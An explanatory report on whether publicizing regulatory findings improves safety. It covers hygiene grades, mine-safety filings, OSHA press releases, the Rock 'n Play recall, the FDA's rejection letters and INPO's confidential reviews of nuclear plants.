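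It is less clear that compulsory display makes kitchens cleaner. Among businesses that reported a rating of 4 or less, 83% in Wales, 80% in Northern Ireland and 82% in England said they were making changes to improve it. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how much any business changed. But if compulsion gave owners a much stronger motive to improve, one might expect a lower figure in England, where display is voluntary.

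England may follow its neighbors in making display compulsory. In March 2026 the board of the Food Standards Agency agreed the scope of a reform program that will explore the change, but the program still has to develop proposals. In the telephone survey, 86% of English businesses thought compulsory display would be a good thing. The share was 90% among those rated 5 and 59% among those rated 3 or less. Whitworth (2026) reports in *FSAI backs display of food hygiene ratings* that Ireland's food safety authority has recommended a rating scheme, but that it is still years from operating.

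### Why people read a letter on a door

Anyone can look up an English restaurant's rating on the Food Standards Agency's website. A café that doesn't display its rating of 1 therefore hides it only from customers who don't look it up, though that is probably most of them.

A grade card on the door reaches people while they are still choosing where to eat, often with another restaurant nearby. They can read it quickly and don't need any technical knowledge to understand it. Los Angeles restaurants could have posted their own inspection scores before 1998, and Jin and Leslie suspect that they didn't because there was no standard format. A score of 92 means little to someone who doesn't know how the restaurant next door scored.

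An experiment in San Francisco shows how much the presentation of hygiene scores matters. In *Digitizing Disclosure* (2020), Dai and Luca report that when the review site Yelp began showing restaurants' scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Yelp then added a prominent alert to the pages of the worst restaurants, using the same cutoff for a low score, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

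Where a rating is displayed matters for the same reason. The Welsh display law requires restaurants to show their rating at the door but not on their website, and only 8% of Welsh businesses with a website showed it there, compared with 9% in England. In England, 72% of takeaways and sandwich shops now sell through at least one of three large delivery apps, so many of their customers never see a rating posted at the door.

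A letter grade indicates whether customers should worry, but it doesn't identify the faults and can make a restaurant look better than it is. Under the Los Angeles rules, a kitchen loses 5 points for keeping food at the wrong temperature and another 5 for failing to wash its utensils properly. A kitchen with only these two faults scores 90 and gets an A. An owner who wants to fix the kitchen, or an insurer setting a premium, needs the inspector's full report.

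## Publicising safety violations at mines and workplaces

Restaurant hygiene grades warn the customers who might get sick, but most coal buyers never go near a mine, so publicity about its dangers has to influence someone else. Two American policies provide evidence on whether such publicity works. One required mining companies to report their already disclosed safety records to investors, and the other sent news of workplace violations to local newspapers.

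### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress was then preparing the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of financial regulation, and Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia added section 1503 on mine safety. Rockefeller argued that companies did not have to make their safety records public. But the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines, had published every mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually posting inspection results within a day.

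Section 1503 required companies registered with the SEC to repeat much of this in their quarterly and annual reports. For each mine, they had to list inspectors' citations for serious violations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths. They also had to announce any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards, within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. Companies normally report only what might affect an investor's decisions, but section 1503 has no such limit, so even Berkshire Hathaway had to report on the mines it owned through an electricity company.

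*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with 23,533 whose owners did not. Using data from 2002 to 2013, it measured how much each group changed after the law and attributed the difference between the two changes to the filings.

Citations per inspection hour fell by 11% at the disclosing mines relative to the others, and serious injuries fell by 13%. Before the law, the disclosing mines had roughly 1.5 serious injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so the 13% fall meant about one fewer a year for every 500.

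As with restaurant grades, inspectors might have become more lenient once their findings had larger consequences. Minor citations, which companies don't have to disclose, also fell. They should have risen if inspectors had been relabeling serious citations as minor ones.

Public anger over Upper Big Branch could also have affected publicly traded companies more than private ones. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when another mine disaster led to a safety law that covered every mine, and found that the two groups responded alike. The groups had also followed similar trends before 2010, and the public companies did not start selling more of their worst mines to private owners. These checks make the filings the most likely explanation, though evidence from one law passed after one disaster can't rule out every other one.

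The improvement came with a 7.1% fall in coal output per hour of work. The researchers assume a wage of $25 an hour, an output of four tons an hour and a price of $50 a ton, so labor costs 12.5% of revenue. Losing 7.1% of that is equivalent to about 0.9% of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* and the researchers' own abstract both give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which makes the loss of output look about eight times smaller than it was.

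### Why repeating public information could matter

Few people looked at MSHA's website, which ranked about 54,500th among American sites. Those who did could struggle to tell who was responsible, because the database often listed a subsidiary or joint venture as a mine's owner. The financial reports covered all of a company's mines in one place, where investors and journalists already looked. Top executives also had to certify those reports every quarter, which may have drawn their attention to safety or made them ashamed of a bad record.

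Share prices suggest that investors learned something from the filings. When imminent danger orders appeared only on MSHA's website, the owners' share prices did not clearly react. Once companies also had to report the orders in filings, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market over five days. A company's first such filing had a larger effect, about 2% over two days. Mutual funds, especially those that advertised socially responsible investment, also reduced their holdings in a company in quarters when it reported an order.

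Reactions to individual filings can't be the whole explanation. Of the 151 companies covered, 114 filed no 8-K about an imminent danger order between 2010 and 2014, and several of the share-price results are only weakly significant. Some companies may have improved safety to avoid ever having to file one. Others may have responded to the quarterly lists, or acted because their own executives were alarmed to read them.

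### Press releases about large penalties

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees safety in most American workplaces other than mines. It and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of these workplaces in 2016. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large.

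The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, as some had already been doing. In April 2009, for example, OSHA issued $73,275 in penalties to a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day. David Michaels, who became head of OSHA later that year, called the approach "regulation by shaming".

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to measure the effect on other employers. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but is more likely to appear in a press release. Johnson therefore compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry near those just above and just below the cut-off.

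This comparison would fail if employers could bargain their penalties down to just below the cut-off. OSHA never announced the cut-off, and in a 2017 version of the paper Johnson found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side of it. Los Angeles restaurant scores, by contrast, spiked at the cut-off for an A.

OSHA's offices did not strictly follow the rule for issuing press releases. In the cases used to study workplaces within 5 kilometers, crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. It was followed by an average of 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at those workplaces. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per inspection, a reduction of 73% from the average of 2.3 without a release.

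The paper's online appendix by Johnson gives the effect over larger areas. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the other two.

| Workplaces in the same industry within | Average violations in the comparison group | Fewer violations per inspection after a release | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37% |
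| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30% |

News coverage of the study usually quotes the 73% reduction, which is the least precise estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true reduction could be less than a fifth. The evidence that some reduction occurred is stronger. The effect disappeared when Johnson tested false cut-offs at other penalty levels, and before 2009 the $40,000 cut-off made a difference only in the regions that already used it. The improvement lasted throughout the study's three-year follow-up but did not extend to other industries.

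The evidence on injuries is much weaker. Johnson's 2017 version counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers. Areas around workplaces just above the cut-off had 47% fewer of these inspections than average. But crossing the cut-off led to a release only about a quarter of the time, so if the releases caused the whole fall, each one would have to have prevented far more accidents than usually happen. These accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can change the result greatly. The releases may well have prevented some, but Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) goes too far in treating it as certain that a press release can save lives.

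### How many inspections one release replaced

Johnson's published estimate is that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In the three years after a release, OSHA conducts about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometers, and finds 30% fewer violations. An earlier study found that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. With these rounded figures,

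311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194,

which is close to 210.

The 2017 version of the paper put the number at 40 or more, because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometers. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the area considered. The calculation also counts a press release's effect on neighboring workplaces, but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. On the other hand, it leaves out any improvement at workplaces that OSHA never inspected.

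Either number would make press releases remarkably cheap, but OSHA can't use them instead of inspectors. Without an inspection there is nothing to publicize.

### What employers were afraid of

Johnson thinks employers mainly feared how their workers would respond. Workers who read about violations at a similar plant nearby may ask for safer conditions or higher pay, or leave. They can press such demands more effectively where unions are strong, and non-union employers in those areas may also improve conditions to keep a union out.

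The results fit this explanation. In counties with more unionized workplaces, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection within 10 kilometers, from an average of 2.37. It had no effect in counties with fewer unionized workplaces or in "right-to-work" states, where workers can decline to pay dues to the union that bargains for them. These states tend to differ in other ways too, such as having generally more pro-business laws, so unions may not be the whole reason.

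Another possibility is that the releases reminded employers that OSHA might inspect them next. Michaels thought some employers reacted this way. Johnson reasoned that employers who read the releases for clues about OSHA's priorities would mostly fix the kinds of violation mentioned in them. But violations of those kinds and violations of all other kinds each fell by 0.22 per inspection.

This is less conclusive than it looks, because the violations in the releases were rarer to begin with. They fell by about 25%, compared with about 15% for the others. The union results are harder to explain by fear of inspections, unless workers in places with weak unions are also less likely to report their employers to OSHA.

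Customers can also react. Duke University reports that Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about it, and that company lawyers told Michaels their clients feared the releases more than the fines. OSHA can still propose a fine of at most $16,550 for an "other-than-serious" violation (OSHA, 2026).

Local newspapers seem to have mattered too, since releases had larger effects where the main local paper was small and thus more likely to print the story. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that the decline of unions and local news could make releases less effective, although social media might reach some of the same people.

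### Hidden injuries

Publicity gives employers a reason to hide injuries as well as to prevent them. Miners may also keep quiet about a minor injury if their pay depends on the mine's safety record.

Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that killed a miner, caused permanent disability or kept the miner off work for at least a week, because these are difficult to conceal and failing to report one can lead to up to five years in prison. Mining companies also had less reason to hide nonfatal injuries because, apart from deaths, the new disclosures mostly concerned what inspectors found. The fall in coal output is further evidence that working practices changed, since hiding an injury does not slow down mining. A manager could still keep an injury out of the count by bringing the miner back on light duty after six days, but that probably doesn't account for a 13% fall in injuries.

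Johnson's main results come from violations that inspectors recorded, which employers cannot simply leave off a form. However, workers might have stopped complaining to OSHA, and that would have changed which workplaces it inspected. In the 2017 version of the paper, the effect was almost the same among inspections that OSHA had planned in advance.

Both policies publicised the findings of government inspectors. Publishing injury totals reported by employers would give employers a much stronger reason to undercount.

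### Shaming before an appeal

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that OSHA's press releases punished employers before any hearing. The releases referred to "fines" and "findings" when OSHA had only proposed penalties and made allegations. Some called a violation "egregious" or blamed it for a death, and the employer could not contest these claims in court because they were not part of the legal charge. In one case, OSHA accused an employer of "blatant disregard" over paperwork, and a court dismissed all the charges years later.

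Mining companies have a similar complaint. They must report penalties to investors even while contesting them, according to Claims Journal (2011). An article in the trade magazine Coal People objected that companies have to disclose enforcement actions even though MSHA later reduces or withdraws a substantial proportion of them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended OSHA's releases as a way to prevent violations by other employers, rather than as an extra punishment. Cato's article argues that harming someone to deter others is a punishment, and one that Congress never authorized. Punishment is a reasonable description of how the policy works, since employers would have little reason to fear a release that didn't harm the company it named.

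Delaying publication until every appeal is resolved could leave workers uninformed about a hazard for years. Letting employers challenge findings privately before publication, as the PCAOB allows, would be quicker but would hide what was removed. OSHA could keep publishing immediately and address many of Cato's complaints by describing allegations as such, leaving out claims that an employer can't contest, and publicizing the result of any appeal. Johnson's study doesn't show whether harsh wording makes publicity more effective.

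Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, objected that the policy would publicise an employer with a single very expensive violation but not one with 100 minor violations and a total penalty of $5,000. He also doubted that a press release could reduce injuries across an area or an industry, given how many other things affect them.

### OSHA's publicity in 2026

Accounts differ on what happened to the policy after Michaels left in 2017. Safety+Health reports that the first Trump administration discontinued it, while Cato's article describes releases that became milder and less frequent but did not stop.

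OSHA now issues press releases about penalties. In August it announced proposed fines of $496,000 against a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that it accuses of willfully exposing workers to silica (OSHA, *News Releases*, 2026). In June it announced proposed fines of $3.5 million against three employers over their response to a chemical spill in Houston (OSHA, 2026). These penalties are far above the old cut-offs, but a list of releases can't show whether OSHA still has a fixed threshold or chooses cases individually. Some headlines still use language that Cato's article criticized, such as "fines" for a penalty the employer may still contest.

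In July 2025 the US Department of Labor (2025) revised its penalty guidelines to reduce the burden on small businesses. If OSHA still bases publicity on the size of the penalty, it will issue fewer press releases as penalties fall, and neighboring employers will hear less about what its inspectors find.

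## Hazard findings on consumer products and medicines

OSHA can name an employer in a press release as soon as it proposes a penalty. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees thousands of kinds of household goods, generally has to notify a manufacturer before naming it. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also did not disclose why it had refused to approve a drug. In both cases the agency knew about the problem, but the firm largely controlled what the public learned about it.

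### Reporting a hazard in confidence

Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must tell the CPSC when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of injury or death. The manufacturer's report can prompt the agency to investigate, but it is not an audit.

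Section 6(b) of the same law limits what the CPSC can then tell the public. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's staff report *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), the agency can disclose what a manufacturer submitted only if it has sued the manufacturer, accepted the manufacturer's voluntary plan to correct the problem, obtained the manufacturer's permission, or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure.

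A second restriction covers any information that would identify a manufacturer, even if it came from someone else. The CPSC must send the manufacturer a summary and normally allow 15 days for comments. It must also ensure that the information is accurate, "fair in the circumstances" and related to the purposes of the law. If the manufacturer still objects, it can ask a court to block the release.

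The incentives are almost the reverse of those in PCAOB inspections. If an audit firm doesn't fix its quality control, the PCAOB publishes the criticism. The CPSC can publish hazard information once a manufacturer agrees to a recall, but a manufacturer that denies there is a problem can stay anonymous unless the agency sues or makes a formal finding.

### The Rock 'n Play Sleeper

Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the toy company Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play in October 2009. It held a baby at a 30-degree angle, and the company marketed it for overnight sleep, although pediatricians advised laying babies flat on a firm surface. Before the launch, Fisher-Price's internal safety committee had said three times that the design was "unacceptable" without research on the baby's position. The company never completed that research, and no law required it to submit any to the Consumer Product Safety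 Commission.

Other warnings were also private. Australia's consumer regulator told Fisher-Price in 2010 that using the product for sleep conflicted with accepted practice. In 2013 an American pediatrician wrote to the company that routine sleep in the product was unsafe. Canada banned the company from marketing it as a sleeper in 2011, but Fisher-Price kept doing so in the United States.

The table follows the case from the first death that the committee's staff say Fisher-Price learned of.

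| Date | Out of public view | What the CPSC told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fisher-Price learned that a 15-week-old baby had died in the product | No warning |
| February 2018 | Fisher-Price reported 14 deaths to the CPSC, whose staff counted 17 | No warning |
| May 31, 2018 | The CPSC was still investigating | Babies had died in inclined sleepers, so parents should use the restraints; no brand named |
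| Early 2019 | The CPSC sent data to the magazine *Consumer Reports* and forgot to remove the names of manufacturers and products | No warning |
| April 1, 2019 | *Consumer Reports*, which had linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play, asked the CPSC for comment; the CPSC gave Fisher-Price 24 hours to respond to a draft warning | No warning |
| April 5, 2019 | Fisher-Price had offered a recall the day before | Ten babies had died in the Rock 'n Play since 2015 after rolling over; stop using it at three months or when the baby can roll |
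| April 12, 2019 | The two sides had finished negotiating | Recall of the product, with more than 30 deaths |

The first warning to name the Rock 'n Play came nearly 14 months after the staff counted 17 deaths. The May 2018 alert was a poor substitute because it referred only to an "inclined sleep product", which parents had to recognize as theirs. Its advice was to fasten the straps and keep using the product.

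Fisher-Price used those months to argue its case. It hired the consulting firm Exponent, which calculated that a baby was less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. Robert Kaye, the CPSC's head of compliance, objected that the calculation relied on sales figures, which greatly undercount cribs because families hand them down or sell them secondhand. If the figures included only half of the cribs in use, the calculated death rate for cribs would be twice the true rate. The public was not told about the calculation or the objection.

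The CPSC thought it still lacked the evidence to decide, so it paid a team led by Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, to test how babies move in inclined sleepers. The team found that none of the products it evaluated was safe for infant sleep. A baby who rolled over had to work harder to keep breathing and tired faster than on a flat surface. The study cost $248,000, or about 0.7% of what Fisher-Price earned from worldwide sales of the Rock 'n Play in 2017. The final report appeared in September 2019, almost ten years after the Rock 'n Play's launch and five months after its recall.

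### How much section 6(b) was to blame

Staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform think the product might still have been on sale in 2021 if the CPSC hadn't released the data by mistake. Kaye told the committee that Mannen's preliminary results and reports of further deaths were also reasons for the agency's sudden urgency. Those might eventually have led to a recall, but the CPSC sent Fisher-Price its draft warning on the same day *Consumer Reports* called, and documents show that neither the agency nor the company had been planning one.

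The CPSC had a way to release information about the deaths without long legal proceedings, although the staff report describes it as unable to do so. One exception the report lists allows disclosure when the agency finds that public health and safety requires it, and in April 2019 the agency shortened the comment period to a day. It could have tried this in 2018, but Section 6(b) made that harder. The law required the CPSC to vouch for the information's accuracy and fairness, and gave Fisher-Price the right to sue, at a time when the agency's own staff were unsure what was killing the babies.

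The CPSC also had little power to act without publicity. It could not order a recall on its own authority. It had to bring an administrative case, which the company could appeal, or persuade a federal court that the danger was imminent. Fisher-Price first offered to stop selling the sleeper and send existing owners a new warning label, but the CPSC held out for refunds.

By then Americans had bought most of the 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays that Fisher-Price sold. A year after the recall, a consumer group surveyed 376 licensed childcare facilities in three states, and one in ten of those caring for babies under a year old still used inclined sleepers. CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023) reports that eight babies died in the product after the recall, bringing the known total to over 90. It attributes the deaths to inadequate incentives for owners to return the sleepers.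 An earlier warning would have reached some parents before they bought one, and preventing a purchase is much easier than getting the product back.

According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022), the agency issued a rule on June 2, 2021 banning inclined sleepers, after the committee had announced a hearing on them.

### The case for notifying manufacturers first

Manufacturers defend section 6(b) by arguing that a false alarm can ruin sales of a safe product, and that a later correction may not restore them. They also say firms will report more to the CPSC if they can do so confidentially.

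The first argument has some merit. Babies die in cribs too, so deaths in a popular product do not by themselves show that the product caused them. Fisher-Price made this point about its own cases, several of which involved extra bedding or existing medical conditions. But an agency can publish a death count with that caveat, and parents might reasonably want to know the count while researchers work out the cause.

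Confidentiality may also encourage some reports. Section 15(b) makes reporting compulsory, but the firm has to judge whether its information reasonably supports a conclusion of danger. Fisher-Price denied that its information supported that conclusion even when it reported 14 deaths. A firm that took the same view and expected immediate publicity might be tempted not to report. Penalties for late reporting reduce that temptation if they are large enough.

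The CPSC can override a manufacturer's objections when it is determined to. In April 2021 it warned families with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, after 39 incidents and the death of a child. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, so the public could at least hear both sides before the company agreed to a recall 18 days later. Its chief executive said the company had been wrong to resist.

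The committee's staff recommended repealing section 6(b) and creating a public database of serious injuries and deaths, listed by manufacturer and product. Congress had not repealed the section by the start of 2025. David Friedman, a former acting head of the federal road safety agency, has called the restriction an anomaly. His agency could discuss defective Takata airbags openly while it pressed for the recall of millions of them.

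### The FDA's refusal letters

Unlike infant sleepers, medicines need FDA approval before an American company can sell them. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, and the FDA's review of its evidence is much like a safety audit. If the FDA decides it cannot approve the drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why and often suggests how to address the problems.

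A company could usually keep a complete response letter from the FDA to itself. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) lists the exceptions: the FDA might release a heavily redacted copy in response to a freedom-of-information request, or include the letter among the documents it released if it later approved the drug. A 1985 regulation even prevents the FDA from revealing that an unapproved application exists, unless its existence is already public (FDA Law Blog's *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow*).

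Investors needed to know whether a company had a drug to sell, and securities law requires companies to disclose information that matters to investors. Companies therefore often announced the FDA's refusals to approve their drugs in press releases they wrote themselves. Only the company and the FDA could compare the press release with the refusal letter, and the FDA was not allowed to discuss what it found in any particular case.

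### What the companies left out

In a 2015 BMJ study, Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and colleagues compared 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 (dates from Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015) with any announcements the companies had made. They reported only aggregate results so that readers could not identify the drugs.

The company issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters (18%), and for another 13 it issued one that contained none of the FDA's reasons for saying no. In these 24 cases (39%), the public therefore learned none of the reasons from the company. The FDA gave 687 reasons across all 61 letters, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, about 14%.

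The 14% figure is easy to misread because the count gives a minor point about manufacturing as much weight as a fatal side effect. Press releases are also short, and the researchers did not expect them to cover everything. A company could mention one reason in ten and still be candid if it picked the most important. Lurie said at the time that the information in the press releases was typically accurate.

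Press releases often left out the most serious findings. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness, and only 19 of the press releases mentioned it. In seven letters the FDA noted that more patients had died among those who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned that. Seven is a small number, and a higher death rate in a trial can be due to chance, but one sentence would have been enough to report it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

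Companies disclosed even less about "refuse-to-file" letters, which the FDA sends when an application is too deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these letters and found that applicants had disclosed receiving 16 of them. Applicants had disclosed only 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave for refusing.

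| | Refused after review | Refused before review |
|---|---|---|
| Letters studied | 61 | 103 |
| Refusals the company disclosed | 82% | 16% |
| FDA's reasons the company disclosed | 14% | 5% |

The theory of silence may explain why companies announced the first kind of refusal so much more often. Investors commonly know roughly when the FDA will finish a review, so they notice if the date passes without news. They may not know that a company has just applied, in which case its silence looks the same as having nothing to report. The kinds of application in the two studies also differed, so this can't be the only explanation.

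Investors who would be suspicious if a company said nothing may be reassured by a press release, even one that leaves out six of every seven reasons. AI developers that summarize outside assessments of their own models could likewise reassure readers while leaving out findings.

### Publication begins in 2025

An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the head of an advocacy group, reports that Scott Gottlieb supported publication at his confirmation hearing for FDA commissioner but later decided against it.

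In July 2025, under Marty Makary, a later commissioner, the FDA began publishing the letters. It released more than 200 dated 2020 to 2024 and called this "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that all of them concerned drugs the FDA had since approved, and that most were already on its website.

A much more important change came in September 2025, when the FDA released 89 letters about drugs that it had not approved or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly. Oncology Pipeline's *Real transparency on FDA rejections* reported that some known refusals from the period seemed to be missing, so even this collection may have been incomplete.

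Before publication, the FDA removes what it considers trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. It decides this without consulting the company.

### Is publication legal?

The FDA justified the policy partly by citing an executive order that directs agencies to release scientific information with a substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. But an executive order can't override a statute, and the 1985 regulation remains in force. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said publishing some of the letters is "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). CSPI (2026), a consumer group that Lurie went on to lead, wants the FDA to publish more refusals but calls the current legal basis unclear.

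In April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the firm argued that publishing complete response letters (CRLs) violates freedom-of-information and trade-secrets law, and that the FDA changed a long-standing policy without explaining why or considering companies that had relied on it.

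The firm reviewed 127 published letters about unapproved drugs. At least 36 of them (28%) concerned applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged, which is strong evidence that the FDA broke its own regulation. In those cases, outsiders also could not have treated the company's silence as a bad sign.

The petition also objects that the FDA left substantive information about what was wrong with the application in almost half of the letters, but that information is why most readers would want the letters. Its objection is stronger for the four letters that it says contained detailed and highly sensitive clinical information, since a competitor might use those details to design its own trials.

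The petition asks the FDA to notify a company before publishing its rejection letter. BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* reports that the company would have 10 days to object. If the FDA decided to publish anyway, the company would have a few more days to seek a court order. This resembles section 6(b), except that the company could not object that the letter was unfair, though it could object that a passage was a trade secret.

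Even a narrow right to object can cause long delays if companies use it on every page. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, suggests a way to limit this in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026). Companies would have to give the page and line of each passage they want redacted and justify the redaction, and the FDA would decide. The European Union's drug regulator already works this way. Lenarczyk and her coauthors would also set a deadline for publication and have the FDA write a neutral summary if redactions made a letter unreadable.

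### Who benefits from the letters

Companies developing similar drugs can use the letters to learn which trial designs the FDA found inadequate. The petition calls this free-riding on knowledge that another company spent months and a lot of money to obtain. This harms the first company and may discourage some research. But if the failed trial exposed volunteers to a dangerous drug, there is a strong reason to stop a competitor from repeating it.

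Another critic, in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*, objects that the main readers of the disclosures are financial analysts and that public health should not be confused with investor relations. Patients do have less to gain from them than parents did from a warning about the Rock 'n Play, because a refusal already keeps a new drug off the market, whereas Fisher-Price went on selling its sleeper. The patients most likely to benefit are those considering a trial of the refused drug or a similar one.

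Publication might also make the FDA's reviews less frank. RAPS's *Expert* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, is concerned that publication could hinder discussion between the agency and companies. The regulatory consultant Steven Grossman expects both sides to write more carefully and then get used to publication.

### Early signs of an effect

Analysts think companies have become more forthcoming. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen describes a company that, before the policy, kept insisting it did not understand what the FDA wanted. When Baral obtained the FDA's letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, they showed that the FDA had been clear and consistent. A company that made the same claim now could be contradicted within days. Debevoise also warns that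 shareholders could sue if a company's statements don't match the letter.

In February 2026 Disc Medicine published its refusal letter when it announced that the FDA had turned down its drug for a rare disease. This is only one company, and its chief executive praised the new policy. Baral had not seen any formal quantitative study of the policy's effects. Repeating Lurie's comparison on refusals since September 2025 would be a good start, and easier than in 2015 because the letters are now public.

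The FDA's indecision about publishing rejection letters may help researchers test whether publication makes companies more candid. The agency stopped publishing in April 2026 after the petition, then released 14 letters on July 10, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). Makary, who has since left, had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. The agency also planned to propose a rule in October that would expand the commissioner's discretion over the letters (RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported on November 12 that publication seemed to have stopped again. If companies' announcements become vaguer whenever the FDA stops publishing, that would be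 good evidence that the letters had made companies more candid.

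## Confidential reviews of nuclear plants and banks

Nuclear operators and banks can argue that confidentiality makes reviews more useful and protects the public. This gives them a better case for secrecy than a drug company that objects to the publication of its refusal letter, mostly to protect itself.

Many important questions at a nuclear plant require judgment, such as whether supervisors tolerate sloppy work. A reviewer who may have to defend every sentence in a newspaper or in court will prefer safer subjects, such as overdue valve tests. A reviewer who writes for a few senior people can be blunter and can ask for more than the law requires, since no outsider will mistake a failure to meet the higher standard for a danger. Companies may also lend good engineers to review a competitor if nobody can use the results in an advertisement. Publishing a bank's weakness can cause the failure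 that the examiners hoped to prevent.

### Peer review after Three Mile Island

A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review those plants. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling held up INPO as an example to the oil industry and described how its reviews worked at the time.

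A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that review only. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more weeks writing up their findings. INPO now also monitors plants continuously, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

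Each plant gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. The table draws on the commission's account and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

| Reader | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| The company's chief executive and plant managers | The full report and the grade |
| Chief executives of the other nuclear companies | Every plant's grade, at a closed annual meeting |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners own jointly | The reports, at INPO's office |
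| The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator | The report, if the company shows it to NRC staff at the plant; INPO also alerts the NRC to serious problems |
| Other plants | Useful lessons, without the name of the plant |
| The public | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |

At the annual meeting, a chief executive whose plant received a grade of 4 must explain why on the spot. INPO then congratulates the plants that received a 1 at a larger dinner, an honor one former executive compared to an Academy Award. The insurer charges more to insure plants with poor grades. It expects its customers to belong to INPO, so a company that quit or lost its membership would struggle to get insurance.

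Nuclear executives have good reason to care about safety at rival plants. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, and if the damage exceeded that plant's insurance, federal law would make all the other owners contribute money. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes industry leaders' sense of their shared fate with the phrase "hostages of each other", the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the industry.

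Electricity customers have little reason to penalize a dangerous reactor several hundred miles away, but INPO gives its findings to people who would lose money in an accident and can pressure the plant's managers.

### Private warnings at Peach Bottom

The oil spill commission treats the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as the case that established INPO's authority. Documents from the time suggest that INPO was right about the plant but had trouble getting anyone to act.

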